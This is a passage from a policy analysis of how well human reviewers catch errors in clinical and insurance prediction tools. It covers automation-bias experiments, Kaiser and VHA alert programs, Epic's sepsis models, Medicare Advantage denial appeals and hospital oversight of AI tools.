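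Even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In the Jabbour group's 2025 experiment, accuracy fell by 10 points for physicians and 18 points for nurse practitioners and physician assistants when they saw the flagged scores. The nurse researchers write in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Their own experiment is weak evidence on this, because only 12 of its 462 participants were licensed nurses.

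The difference may come from the type of experience. An advanced resident who has completed a breast imaging rotation has seen a lot of similar images and learned the correct diagnosis for many of them. A ward nurse or an insurer's physician may have worked for 20 years without finding out which of the forecasts they saw were wrong. If so, hospitals and insurers cannot rely on seniority alone to choose reviewers.

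### Explanations

At Duke, emergency physicians often asked why the sepsis model had flagged a patient. The experiments provide little evidence that giving them a reason would help them reject a bad alert.

In the nurse experiment, participants followed the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, even when the highlighted data did not support it. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the bar "swept everything else away".

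*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions. Adding a map of the areas that had influenced the model raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

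This is less surprising given that an explanation in the form of an image map shows which parts of the image influenced the model's output, but not whether they justify it. The reviewer must still read the image to detect an error, and a plausible explanation may make that seem less necessary. An explanation would be more useful if it included something the reviewer could quickly check, such as a lactate value that the tool had recorded as 8 when the laboratory reported 0.8.

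### Judging the case first

Another proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the output. The output then cannot influence that judgment, and any disagreement between the two is visible.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's feedback and could then change it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the loss was 9.6 points. These losses are smaller than in many of the other experiments, but no comparison group saw the feedback first, so it is unclear how much the order mattered. The task may also have been easier.

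Having physicians assess each case from scratch also eliminates the time savings that are one reason insurers use software. It would be more practical to do this with a random sample of cases. A hospital or insurer could then compare decisions made with and without the output and estimate how strongly its reviewers follow the tool.

### Warnings on doubtful cases

If reviewers could concentrate on the outputs most likely to be wrong, they might correct more errors without spoiling many correct outputs. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings meant to help reviewers do this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomized 72 physicians with AI training into two groups, and both evaluated six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the vignettes contained planted errors. One group saw only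 the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each case. The rating was the average of ratings from three different language models.

The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that a simple change in presentation can help reviewers, although the true effect could be quite small. The trial combined the two kinds of cue, so it cannot show which one worked.

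It is also debatable whether the physicians or the other language models noticed the errors. This matters to the argument for human review, though not to the patient in a given case. If all the models miss the same error, the light will be green even though the advice is wrong, and a physician who has learned to trust green lights may be even less careful.

In a 2025 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues tested hiding doubtful outputs instead. For 134 of the 259 clinicians, the model withheld the flagged scores and displayed a message that it "defers to you". Treatment accuracy in this group was 55%, compared with 50% for clinicians who saw the scores and 62% for clinicians without AI. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant.

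This modest improvement hid a change in the type of mistake. Unnecessary treatment returned to about the level without AI, at 41% of the decisions where no treatment was needed. But clinicians failed to give needed treatment 42% of the time, which was worse than the 31% without AI and no better than when they saw the wrong scores. Before starting, they had confirmed that they understood a withheld score did not mean the patient was healthy. Some may still have read it that way, or may have focused on the conditions that had scores.

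Clinicians who had used decision support tools before seemed less affected when the model withheld scores. Their rate of missed treatment rose by 2 points, compared with 13 points for the others. The experienced users were also more likely to be physicians and tended to be older, so it is hard to say whether practice with such tools made the difference.

Withholding scores would probably work less well in practice. The researchers could hide every wrong score, along with a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect filter, because they knew the correct diagnoses, which a hospital would not. Clinicians also treated less when the tool gave no score, even after confirming that a missing score meant nothing, which supports a concern about patients whom a tool does not flag.

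### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers who learn to distrust a tool may overrule it when it is right. Some experiments on automation bias leave out this error, though it can do more damage than accepting wrong outputs when a tool is usually correct.

Tajima cites an experiment in which 223 physicians and nurses judged whether the skin around a wound was damaged by moisture. A correct AI recommendation multiplied the odds of a right answer by ten, while a wrong one significantly reduced accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes the benefit as a tenfold increase in the probability of a right answer, but odds and probability are different. For someone who is right half the time without help, multiplying the odds by ten raises the probability of a right answer to 91%, which is less than double. A reviewer who rejects correct advice still gives up a large benefit.

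*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* used two indices to measure how primary care physicians and medical students responded to advice when diagnosing ear infections. One measured how far wrong advice pulled participants toward a wrong diagnosis, and the other measured how far they clung to their own wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. Values above 1 indicated a problem. Students scored worst on both, with 1.4 for following wrong advice and 1.1 for resisting correct advice. Physicians with at least 11 years of experience scored 0.9 and 0.68. In this experiment, too much and too little trust in the tool occurred largely in the same group, which was poor at telling good advice from bad.

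People may also be unable to tell afterwards whether the advice helped. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so a high rating did not distinguish useful from harmful influence. A hospital that surveys staff about whether a tool helps would have the same difficulty.

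This is a reason to be careful with general warnings. Telling staff that the tool makes mistakes may raise *c*, but will probably also raise *s*. If the tool is right 90% of the time, each extra percentage point of *s* cancels out nine points of *c*. A warning that applies only to doubtful cases avoids much of the increase in *s*, provided it identifies those cases reasonably well.

### How far the results apply to real reviews

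The experiments contain many more errors than a good tool would produce. Dratsch made 30% of the suggestions wrong, and Qazi's group planted errors in half of the vignettes. Participants who see several obvious errors in an hour may become suspicious, so reviewers who see one error a month might detect an even smaller share. But a clinician who uses one tool for a year has time to learn its typical mistakes, while a participant who reads six vignettes does not.

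Alerts are an exception because false ones are at least as common on the ward as in laboratory experiments. About four in five alerts are false at Stanford's threshold, so the greater risk there is alert fatigue.

It is uncertain how much reviewers adjust to a tool's error rate. Tajima cites an experiment in which laypeople used a model to predict the outcomes of speed dates. When told that the model was 60% accurate, they agreed with it about 75% of the time. When told that it was 95% accurate, they agreed only slightly more often, about 82% of the time. Clinicians have more training and more at stake, but an insurer or hospital should not assume that publishing a tool's error rate will lead staff to rely on the tool to the right degree.

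Clinicians' answers to vignettes do not affect a patient. In the 2025 respiratory failure experiment, clinicians received a $50 gift card for a survey that took about 20 minutes. With a real patient, they might be more careful and could examine the patient again or ask a colleague, but they would also have interruptions and other patients waiting. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of language models in diagnosis have used static written cases or structured tasks, in which clinicians do not have to gather information during a consultation.

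The vignettes also made detection easier in one respect, because they included the information participants needed to recognize a wrong output. An insurer's physician who reads only a summary may not have this information.

Results from experiments with language models apply only partly to risk scores. A recommendation to treat pneumonia is wrong if the patient does not have pneumonia, and a physician can compare the model's argument with the chart. A 30% risk of sepsis is not wrong just because the patient stays well, since seven in ten patients with that risk should stay well. The 2025 respiratory failure experiment avoided this problem by using 50 as a cutoff, and Atman's group relied on experts to decide which estimates were reasonable, but a nurse on a ward has no such reference for judging whether a score is wrong.

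None of these experiments tested insurance reviewers, whose task differs from diagnosis. An insurer could test its medical directors on its own closed cases. It could give them the same patient's records with an accurate forecast, a forecast a week too short, or no forecast, and compare how many ended coverage. If the short forecast led to more denials, the forecast would be influencing decisions that the company says physicians make without it.

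## What review achieves in hospitals and insurance plans

Staff on a ward or at an insurer have to check a model's output alongside their other work, unlike people in the experiments. The fourth premise of the argument for human review is that staff can still act on what they notice under these conditions. The evidence comes from hospitals that have measured their alert programs and from insurers' records of denials and appeals.

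Any review program raises three separate questions: whether staff responded to the output, whether they corrected it when it was wrong, and whether patients did better. A nurse can answer every alert within minutes and agree with all of them, including the false ones. Patients can do better because an alert brought a nurse to the bedside sooner, even if nobody corrected the tool's output.

### Remote nurses at Kaiser

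Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated Kaiser's alerts as the program spread to 19 hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019. They compared 15,487 hospital stays with a live alert to 28,462 stays at hospitals that had not yet started the program. They identified the comparison group by calculating patients' scores afterwards and selecting those who would have triggered an alert.

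Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of the patients with live alerts had died, compared with 20.4% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the patients and for trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with live alerts (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The researchers estimate that the program prevented about 3 deaths for every 1,000 ward patients. Mortality did not rise among patients who triggered no alert, so there was no sign that attention to flagged patients harmed the rest.

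AHRQ reports that Kaiser's rapid response nurses followed the required steps more than 90% of the time, measured by whether they documented an assessment and an intervention within three hours. Kaiser had kept their workload manageable. According to *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*, the program handles about 16,000 alerts a year in 21 hospitals, or roughly two per hospital per day. Duke Raleigh Hospital, which began sending deterioration alerts to a team of rounding nurses in January 2026, has a similar average of 2.3 notifications a day, according to DIHI's *Heart Beat Monitor*, a page from Duke's health innovation institute. The threshold that keeps Kaiser's alert volume low also limits its model's sensitivity to 49%.

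It is much harder to say whether Kaiser's nurses corrected the tool's errors. Escobar and colleagues could not identify exactly what clinicians did after an alert, or when, so their results do not show how often a remote nurse was right to dismiss one. They looked for changes in care that might explain the lower mortality, but vital-sign checks, treatments and resuscitation decisions were much the same in both groups. However, fewer patients in the alert group died without a referral to palliative care.

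The program gave each hospital several things at once: a score, a remote nurse to read charts, rapid response nurses with no regular patients, and a standard way of planning care. The extra nurses might have saved lives even if the score had been mediocre, and the results might have been the same if the remote nurses had passed on every alert without reviewing it. The researchers cannot rule out that a broader change in the hospitals' culture was responsible. The order in which hospitals adopted the program was random for only the first three and based on practical considerations for the other 16.

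Earlier studies give further reason for caution. In a smaller randomized trial that Escobar and colleagues describe, showing alerts to clinicians shortened hospital stays but did not reduce intensive care admissions or deaths in the hospital. In another study, frontline nurses largely ignored an automated warning score, and neither intensive care admissions nor deaths changed.

### A duty to review veterans' opioid prescriptions

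The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the federal hospitals and clinics for veterans, came closer to testing the review itself. Its Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) estimates the chance that a patient with an opioid prescription will have an overdose or a suicide-related event in the next year. In March 2018, the VHA ordered its medical centers to have a multidisciplinary team review every patient in the top 1% of risk. It later extended the order to the top 5%, with each center randomly assigned to make the change in February or August 2019.

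The trial covered the 44,042 patients between the two cutoffs, whose predicted risk ranged from about 6% to 17%. Clinicians could see both groups' scores on a dashboard. The expansion added a "very high" risk label and the duty to review, so the comparison largely separates the effect of the label and the duty from the effect of having the tool.

Staff only partly followed the expanded order. During about four months of follow-up, teams recorded reviews for 29.8% of the patients whose review it made mandatory, compared with 4.2% of other patients. The VHA seems to have expected some difficulty. According to *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*, it told a randomly chosen half of its centers that those completing too few reviews would get more support and oversight.

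Patients covered by the order received on average half a protective measure more than the others, such as a kit of naloxone (a drug that reverses overdoses) or a suicide safety plan. The trial's outcomes did not include whether a team thought the score was wrong, partly because the teams' task was to decide what to do about a patient's risk, and they could add a useful measure whether or not they believed the score.

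The results for patients are mixed. In both groups, 12.2% had a recorded serious adverse event, such as an overdose or a fall. The odds of death from any cause were 22% lower under the expanded order (95% confidence interval 6% to 35%), but the researchers added this outcome after the trial had begun and treated it as exploratory. The raw death rates were 6.7% without the order and 6.9% with it. The benefit appeared only after adjustment, though a trial that moves centers from one group to the other does need some adjustment for time.

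A rough calculation suggests that the reviews alone are unlikely to explain a benefit this large. Lowering the odds of death by 22% would reduce a death rate of 6.7% to about 5.3%, a fall of 1.4 percentage points. But the order led to reviews for only about 26 more patients per 100. If those reviews produced the whole benefit, each would have cut a patient's risk of death by more than 5 percentage points, about four-fifths of the average risk. Teams may have chosen the patients in most danger, or the label may have changed the care of patients who never had a formal review. The true benefit may also be smaller than the estimate.

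A later analysis of the same trial found that, among 28,251 patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder, the expanded order raised the odds of death within 90 days by 74% (95% confidence interval 6% to 187%). For those who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but not after it, the odds were almost six times as high as for comparable patients, although that estimate is very imprecise. One possible explanation is that the reviews led some clinicians to stop prescriptions for patients who were dependent on them. If so, stopping the prescriptions could have harmed patients even if the tool had identified the danger correctly and the reviewers had been conscientious.

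### Sepsis alerts

The best-known study of sepsis alerts examined a tool that gave reviewers little useful information. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's first sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

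Most of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged were already getting timely antibiotics. It flagged only 183 who were not, and even a perfect reviewer would have had to check about 38 flagged stays to find one of them. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported much better performance, and one of the researchers attributed the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first model's performance in other validations ranged from worse than chance to strong.

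Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organizations still had the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. In the cases the new version caught, its score typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics or a blood culture.

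The new version is therefore more useful to a reviewer, but the workload is still heavy. A score above the threshold can recur every 15 minutes, and staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The researchers did not set out to measure whether the alerts saved lives.

Some evidence links a quick response to survival. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, describes a study of another sepsis tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, in 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals. After adjustment for other differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But nobody randomized response times, and clinicians may have responded faster on calm, well-staffed shifts, when patients would have received better care anyway.

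Hospitals often measure whether staff completed the sepsis bundle, a set of tests and treatments that Medicare expects within fixed times. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in five emergency departments that combined automated monitoring with nurses who guided the response and physicians who advised remotely. Compliance with the bundle rose from 68.4% to 78.3%.

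This is good evidence that staff completed more of the protocol's steps, but it is a poor measure of their judgment, for the same reason that Duke's weekly reports are. The measure is also partly subjective, because the deadlines run from the moment sepsis began. In a three-hospital study cited by Nguyen and colleagues, reviewers of the same charts agreed on that moment in only 36% of cases. Researchers also disagree about whether compliance saves lives. A large study of Medicare patients found lower mortality when hospitals complied, but staff may have missed steps partly because some patients' illness was harder to recognize.

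Clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) rarely found that sepsis alerts were accurate or gave them new information. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) reports that many physicians in training find the alerts disruptive and unhelpful. These impressions make clinicians less likely to read each alert carefully, but they do not show that the alerts have no effect, since staff may not remember the few that helped.

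### What an override rate shows

The override rate, which the software records automatically, is a poor measure of whether reviewers exercise judgment unless the tool's error rate is also known. The same is true of the rate of agreement. If four in five alerts are false, an override rate of 10% would be alarming, because reviewers would be accepting most of the false alerts.

Clinicians sometimes override an alert to postpone a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert for the Management of Hypertension in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) reports that clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure treatment, or 60%. In 650 of those cases, the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A hospital that counted all the overrides as disagreements would greatly overstate how often its clinicians thought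 the alert was wrong. These alerts applied fixed rules and did not predict anything, but clinicians respond to predictive alerts with much the same buttons.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings that a patient's genes may slow the breakdown of common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37%, and the rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. It varied more by specialty, from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

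The patient's history seems to have mattered a great deal. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, compared with 4% when the patient had not. They seem to have been using judgment, because their decisions varied with a fact about the patient. A hospital would have to follow these patients to know whether that judgment was good, because someone who tolerated the drug last year may still be harmed by a longer course.

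### What happened to 100 denials

In insurance, an appeal leads to a second review of the first reviewer's decision. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) examined these appeals in two reports in June 2026. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) gives the scope as requests from June 2024 at 19 companies with 29.3 million members, about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members.

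The first report, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. The insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. naviHealth, a contractor that handled half of the requests, denied 14%. Insurers denied 11% of the requests they handled themselves, and other contractors denied 9%. The insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed.

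The 95% reversal rate applies only to the denials that someone appealed. Out of 100 denials, 18 were appealed, about 17 of which were reversed and 1 upheld. The other 82 never had a second review. The share of mistaken denials could therefore be anywhere from about 17%, if all 82 were correct, to about 99%, if all 82 were wrong. This range assumes that each reversal corrected a mistake, and the data cannot narrow it.

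The companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two costlier kinds of care. Long-term care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions, often for more than 25 days, and inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, for example after a stroke. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the denial and appeal rates for all three kinds of care, so the calculation can be repeated.

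| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Of 100 denials: reversed | Upheld | Never appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17 | 1 | 82 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13 | 18 | 69 |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13 | 23 | 64 |

The reversal rates differ widely, but the number of reversals per 100 denials is fairly similar. Per 100 requests, the order is the opposite of that for the reversal rates. Insurers denied and later approved about 2 requests for nursing facilities, 7 for rehabilitation facilities and 8 for long-term care hospitals. The 95%, the most striking figure in the two reports, is for nursing facilities, where insurers were least likely to deny a request and later approve it.

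### Why reversals do not measure a model's errors

Appealed denials are a selected group, as with the disputed 90% figure in the nH Predict lawsuit. Among the three types of care, the reversal rate was highest where the fewest people appealed, which is consistent with patients being more likely to appeal when their cases are stronger. But the types of care also have different criteria, which could also explain the pattern, and three data points are too few to separate the two explanations.

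An insurer may also reverse a denial because it has received new records. If a hospital leaves out a therapist's notes and then sends them with the appeal, the first reviewer may have been right to deny the request based on the file at the time, and the second may be right to approve it. The patient still goes without the care in the meantime. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed care by five to six days on average.

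Insurers can have a reason to reverse a denial on appeal even when they think it was correct. If they uphold it, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and a loss there lowers the plan's star rating, the quality score that Medicare publishes. KFF suggests that a plan expecting few appeals might prefer to approve those few. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. That rate is at least as consistent with a company that does not defend these denials as with one that finds a mistake in nearly every case.

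A low reversal rate is also hard to interpret. For rehabilitation facilities, the rate ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. The insurer with the 14% rate may have made sounder initial decisions, or it may have been less willing to reverse them on appeal.

The inspector general's findings also do not show which denials involved a prediction. UnitedHealth says that its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023, more than a year before the month under review. If that is correct, the 97% reversal rate for naviHealth is not evidence about nH Predict's forecasts, though it may be evidence about naviHealth's medical directors.

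This makes the figures more relevant to human review, whatever they show about software. Insurers reversed about 17 of every 100 nursing facility denials on appeal, although the rules required a qualified professional to review each denial before it was issued. The first review may have been careless or lacked important records, or the insurer may have been unwilling to defend it. HHS OIG concludes that some patients were initially denied medically necessary care and is concerned about the denials that nobody appealed. That conclusion is reasonable even if the 95% reversal rate would not apply to the 82 denials that were never appealed.

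Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for patients who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% for everyone else. Some of these patients may have been able to get the care they needed where they lived, or reviewers may have assumed this without checking. We cannot tell which from the reversal rate.

### Data that would isolate the reviewer

To measure what a reviewer contributes, a hospital would need to compare patients whose alerts go through a reviewer with similar patients whose alerts go straight to the treating team. Comparing reviewed alerts with no alerts, as Kaiser did, measures the combined effect of the tool, the reviewer and the extra staff. A third group, for whom the software calculates scores but shows them to nobody, would show what the alerts achieve without a reviewer.

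The hospital would also have to record each alert the reviewer dismissed, the reason, and what happened to the patient over the next day or two. Outcomes alone would not show whether a dismissal was right, because treatment may have prevented the deterioration the tool predicted. Physicians who did not know the reviewer's decision could read a sample of the charts and judge what a careful colleague should have done at the time.

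The most useful step for insurers would be to examine denials that nobody appealed. An independent physician could review a random sample twice, first with only the records that the original reviewer had and then with those that arrived later as well. Disagreement with a denial on the first reading would suggest that the original reviewer had judged wrongly, and a change of mind on the second would suggest that records had been missing. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of mistaken denials to within about 5 percentage points. If the insurer had also logged whether the reviewer saw a forecast, and what it was, the physician could check whether mistakes were more common when the forecast was too short.

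Regulators do not yet collect data this detailed. HHS OIG recommended that CMS regularly gather data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor, but CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. According to KFF, CMS began a pilot this year to collect more detailed data by plan and service and expects to require these data from 2027, but they will not be available for several years. Henry reports in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* that a House committee approved a bill in July to monitor prior authorization in Medicare Advantage more closely. Data on the type of service and the contractor would help CMS find insurers with unusual denial rates, but would not show whether a reviewer had seen a prediction before refusing a request.

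## Who must check the tool itself

A nurse who answers an alert can judge whether that patient is ill, but cannot tell whether the tool misses more patients than it did last year. To find out, someone has to count the tool's results across many patients, including those it never flagged.

A tool's performance can drift, or change over time, as the patients, the data or the hospital's routines change. A threshold can be too high for a particular hospital, so that many sick patients never trigger an alert. A tool can also work less well for one group of patients. Someone who reviews a few alerts per shift might see a patient from that group once a month, and could not tell a pattern from an ordinary mistake.

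The Regulatory Review describes one of Price's examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays. It performed well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others because it had learned to recognize features of the first hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A radiologist at another hospital would have learned little from two or three wrong readings, since every tool produces some.

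### A fault that only the monthly figures show

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, of whom 50 develop sepsis, and its sepsis prediction tool has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At the end of March, the laboratory changes the label on its lactate results. The tool no longer recognizes the results, so it treats every patient's lactate as normal, and fewer patients reach the threshold.

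| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged | 40 | 30 |
| Missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 95 | 76 |
| Total alerts | 135 | 106 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 30% | 28% |

If the hospital has ten wards, each has about one more missed patient in April than in March, which looks like bad luck. The nurses who answer alerts still find about three in ten correct, and they have fewer to answer, so they may think the tool has improved.

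The hospital's overall figures leave little doubt that something is wrong. If the tool were still catching 80% of cases, it would miss 20 or more out of 50 by chance in only about one month in 1,000. But the hospital will notice only if someone counts the missed patients. A dashboard that tracked only alerts would show a lower workload and nearly unchanged accuracy. Counting is harder for deterioration scores, because a good response to an alert can prevent the event it predicted.

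### From inventory to withdrawal

Oversight starts with an inventory of the hospital's tools, because the hospital cannot monitor software it does not know it has. Oversight of each tool continues until the hospital replaces it or switches it off. A hospital could divide the work as follows.

| Step | Administrators | Clinicians | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List every tool, its purpose and the person responsible for it | Report the tools their department uses | Disclose predictive features, including those added in updates |
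| Local validation | Provide past records and an analyst | Define the condition and read disputed charts | Provide test results and known limits |
| Approval | Accept or refuse the tool and fund the staff who will respond | Help set the threshold and decide which errors matter most | Agree by contract to announce changes |
| Monitoring | Count misses and false alarms, overall and by group | Read a sample of charts | Report model changes and provide performance data |
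| Incident reporting | Collect reports and inform the vendor and the board | Report harm and near misses | Investigate and warn other customers |
| Withdrawal | Switch the tool off | Plan how to care for patients without it | Fix the fault or end support |

Most of these tasks appear in some form in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance from the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. They issued it on September 17, 2025, according to Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance* (2025).

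The guidance covers administrative software as well as clinical tools. It recommends that someone with technical expertise lead the work and that the hospital's board receive regular updates. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool and looked for bias, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that represents the hospital's own patients.

A hospital can do its own validation without risk to patients by running the tool silently for a few months, with its scores hidden from everyone. Staff then compare the scores with patients' actual outcomes. The silent run also shows how many alerts each possible threshold would produce, which the hospital needs to know before deciding how many nurses to assign.

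After a tool goes live, the guidance recommends checking it more often the closer it is to decisions about patients. A vendor update may warrant an extra check. However, the guidance gives no level of performance at which a hospital should withdraw a tool. A hospital would do well to set one before approval, because a tool becomes harder to give up as staff get used to it. Many organizations still had Epic's first sepsis model years after the second came out.

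Hospitals should record AI-related incidents in the systems they already use for patient safety. They can also send anonymized details to an outside body such as a Patient Safety Organization, which collects confidential reports from many hospitals. If the lactate fault came from a widely used record system, one hospital's report could alert hundreds of others. The Joint Commission and CHAI want this reporting to be voluntary, to avoid regulation that might hold back innovation. But a hospital that never looks for faults will have none to report, so a lack of reports doesn't show that its tools are working well.

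### Voluntary standards and small hospitals

Joint Commission accreditation matters greatly to hospitals because it is one route to billing Medicare and other insurers. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) point out in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the Joint Commission has not yet made the AI guidance a condition of accreditation, though courts may consider it when they decide what reasonable care requires.

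The Joint Commission (2026) launched a voluntary certification on June 1, 2026. It assesses a hospital's governance, data management, monitoring, efforts to reduce bias, and training, but it does not certify individual tools. A certified hospital has shown that it has a process for finding bad tools, but it may still have some in use.

Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first health system to earn the certification, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackensack Meridian 1st system to earn Joint Commission AI certification*. The system has 18 hospitals and already had several AI committees when it applied, according to TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*. Because applicants must already have processes for responsible use and a single body that manages AI across the system, the first hospitals to qualify will tend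 to be those that needed the least improvement.

Palmieri and colleagues cite a survey published in January 2025, in which 61% of hospitals that used AI or predictive models had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. About four in ten were therefore relying on accuracy figures from elsewhere, though both kinds of check may have become more common since.

The usual objection to local checks is that small hospitals cannot afford them. Palmieri and colleagues report that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Such hospitals tend to buy ready-made software and trust the vendor's assurances, and they may be unable to arrange an independent audit for bias.

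The Joint Commission and CHAI have tried to answer this objection with guidance that lets hospitals use existing quality and safety committees and obtain monitoring from vendors. CHAI has also published playbooks on eight topics, including risk assessment and managing outside suppliers, for organizations "regardless of resource level" (Coalition for Health AI, 2026). These measures will save small hospitals some work, but a vendor that monitors its own product has a reason to be slow to find fault with it.

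Small hospitals also have too few patients to measure a tool's accuracy precisely, and more staff would not solve this problem. If a hospital admits 2,000 people a year and 5% develop sepsis, it has 100 cases a year, or about eight a month. With eight cases, an estimate of 80% sensitivity has a margin of error of more than 25 percentage points. A full year's data would reduce the margin to about 8 points, but it would still be about 25 points for a group that makes up a tenth of the patients.

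Palmieri and colleagues argue that it would be more rational to do much of the work once, centrally, as states do when they license physicians. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to test algorithms for everyone. The Biden administration supported that approach, but the Trump administration opposes it. One concern is that an industry-heavy coalition could entrench the largest vendors and effectively become a regulator.

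A central laboratory could measure accuracy and bias far better than a small hospital can, but it would not notice that one hospital had relabeled its lactate results. A small hospital can check for this by counting each week how many patients have a value for each of the tool's inputs, and staff don't need a statistician to interpret a sudden drop to zero. The best arrangement is probably for a central body to test the model on pooled data while each hospital checks its own data and workflow.

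### Discrimination and disclosure

Hospitals also have a legal duty to look for discrimination. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", which include clinical prediction tools. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these traits as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use.

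The duty to identify tools is based on their inputs, so it can fail to cover some of the worst cases, such as the algorithms that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. The general ban on discrimination could still apply to such a tool, but a hospital would have to compare the tool's errors across groups to find the problem, because the list of inputs would show nothing wrong.

To do either, a hospital needs information from the developer. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic record software, has required developers to support "source attributes", standard details about how they designed and tested a predictive tool. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) linked this information to the nondiscrimination rule and encouraged clinicians to ask for it. The requirement had a wide reach because 99% of hospitals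 reported having certified record software in 2024.

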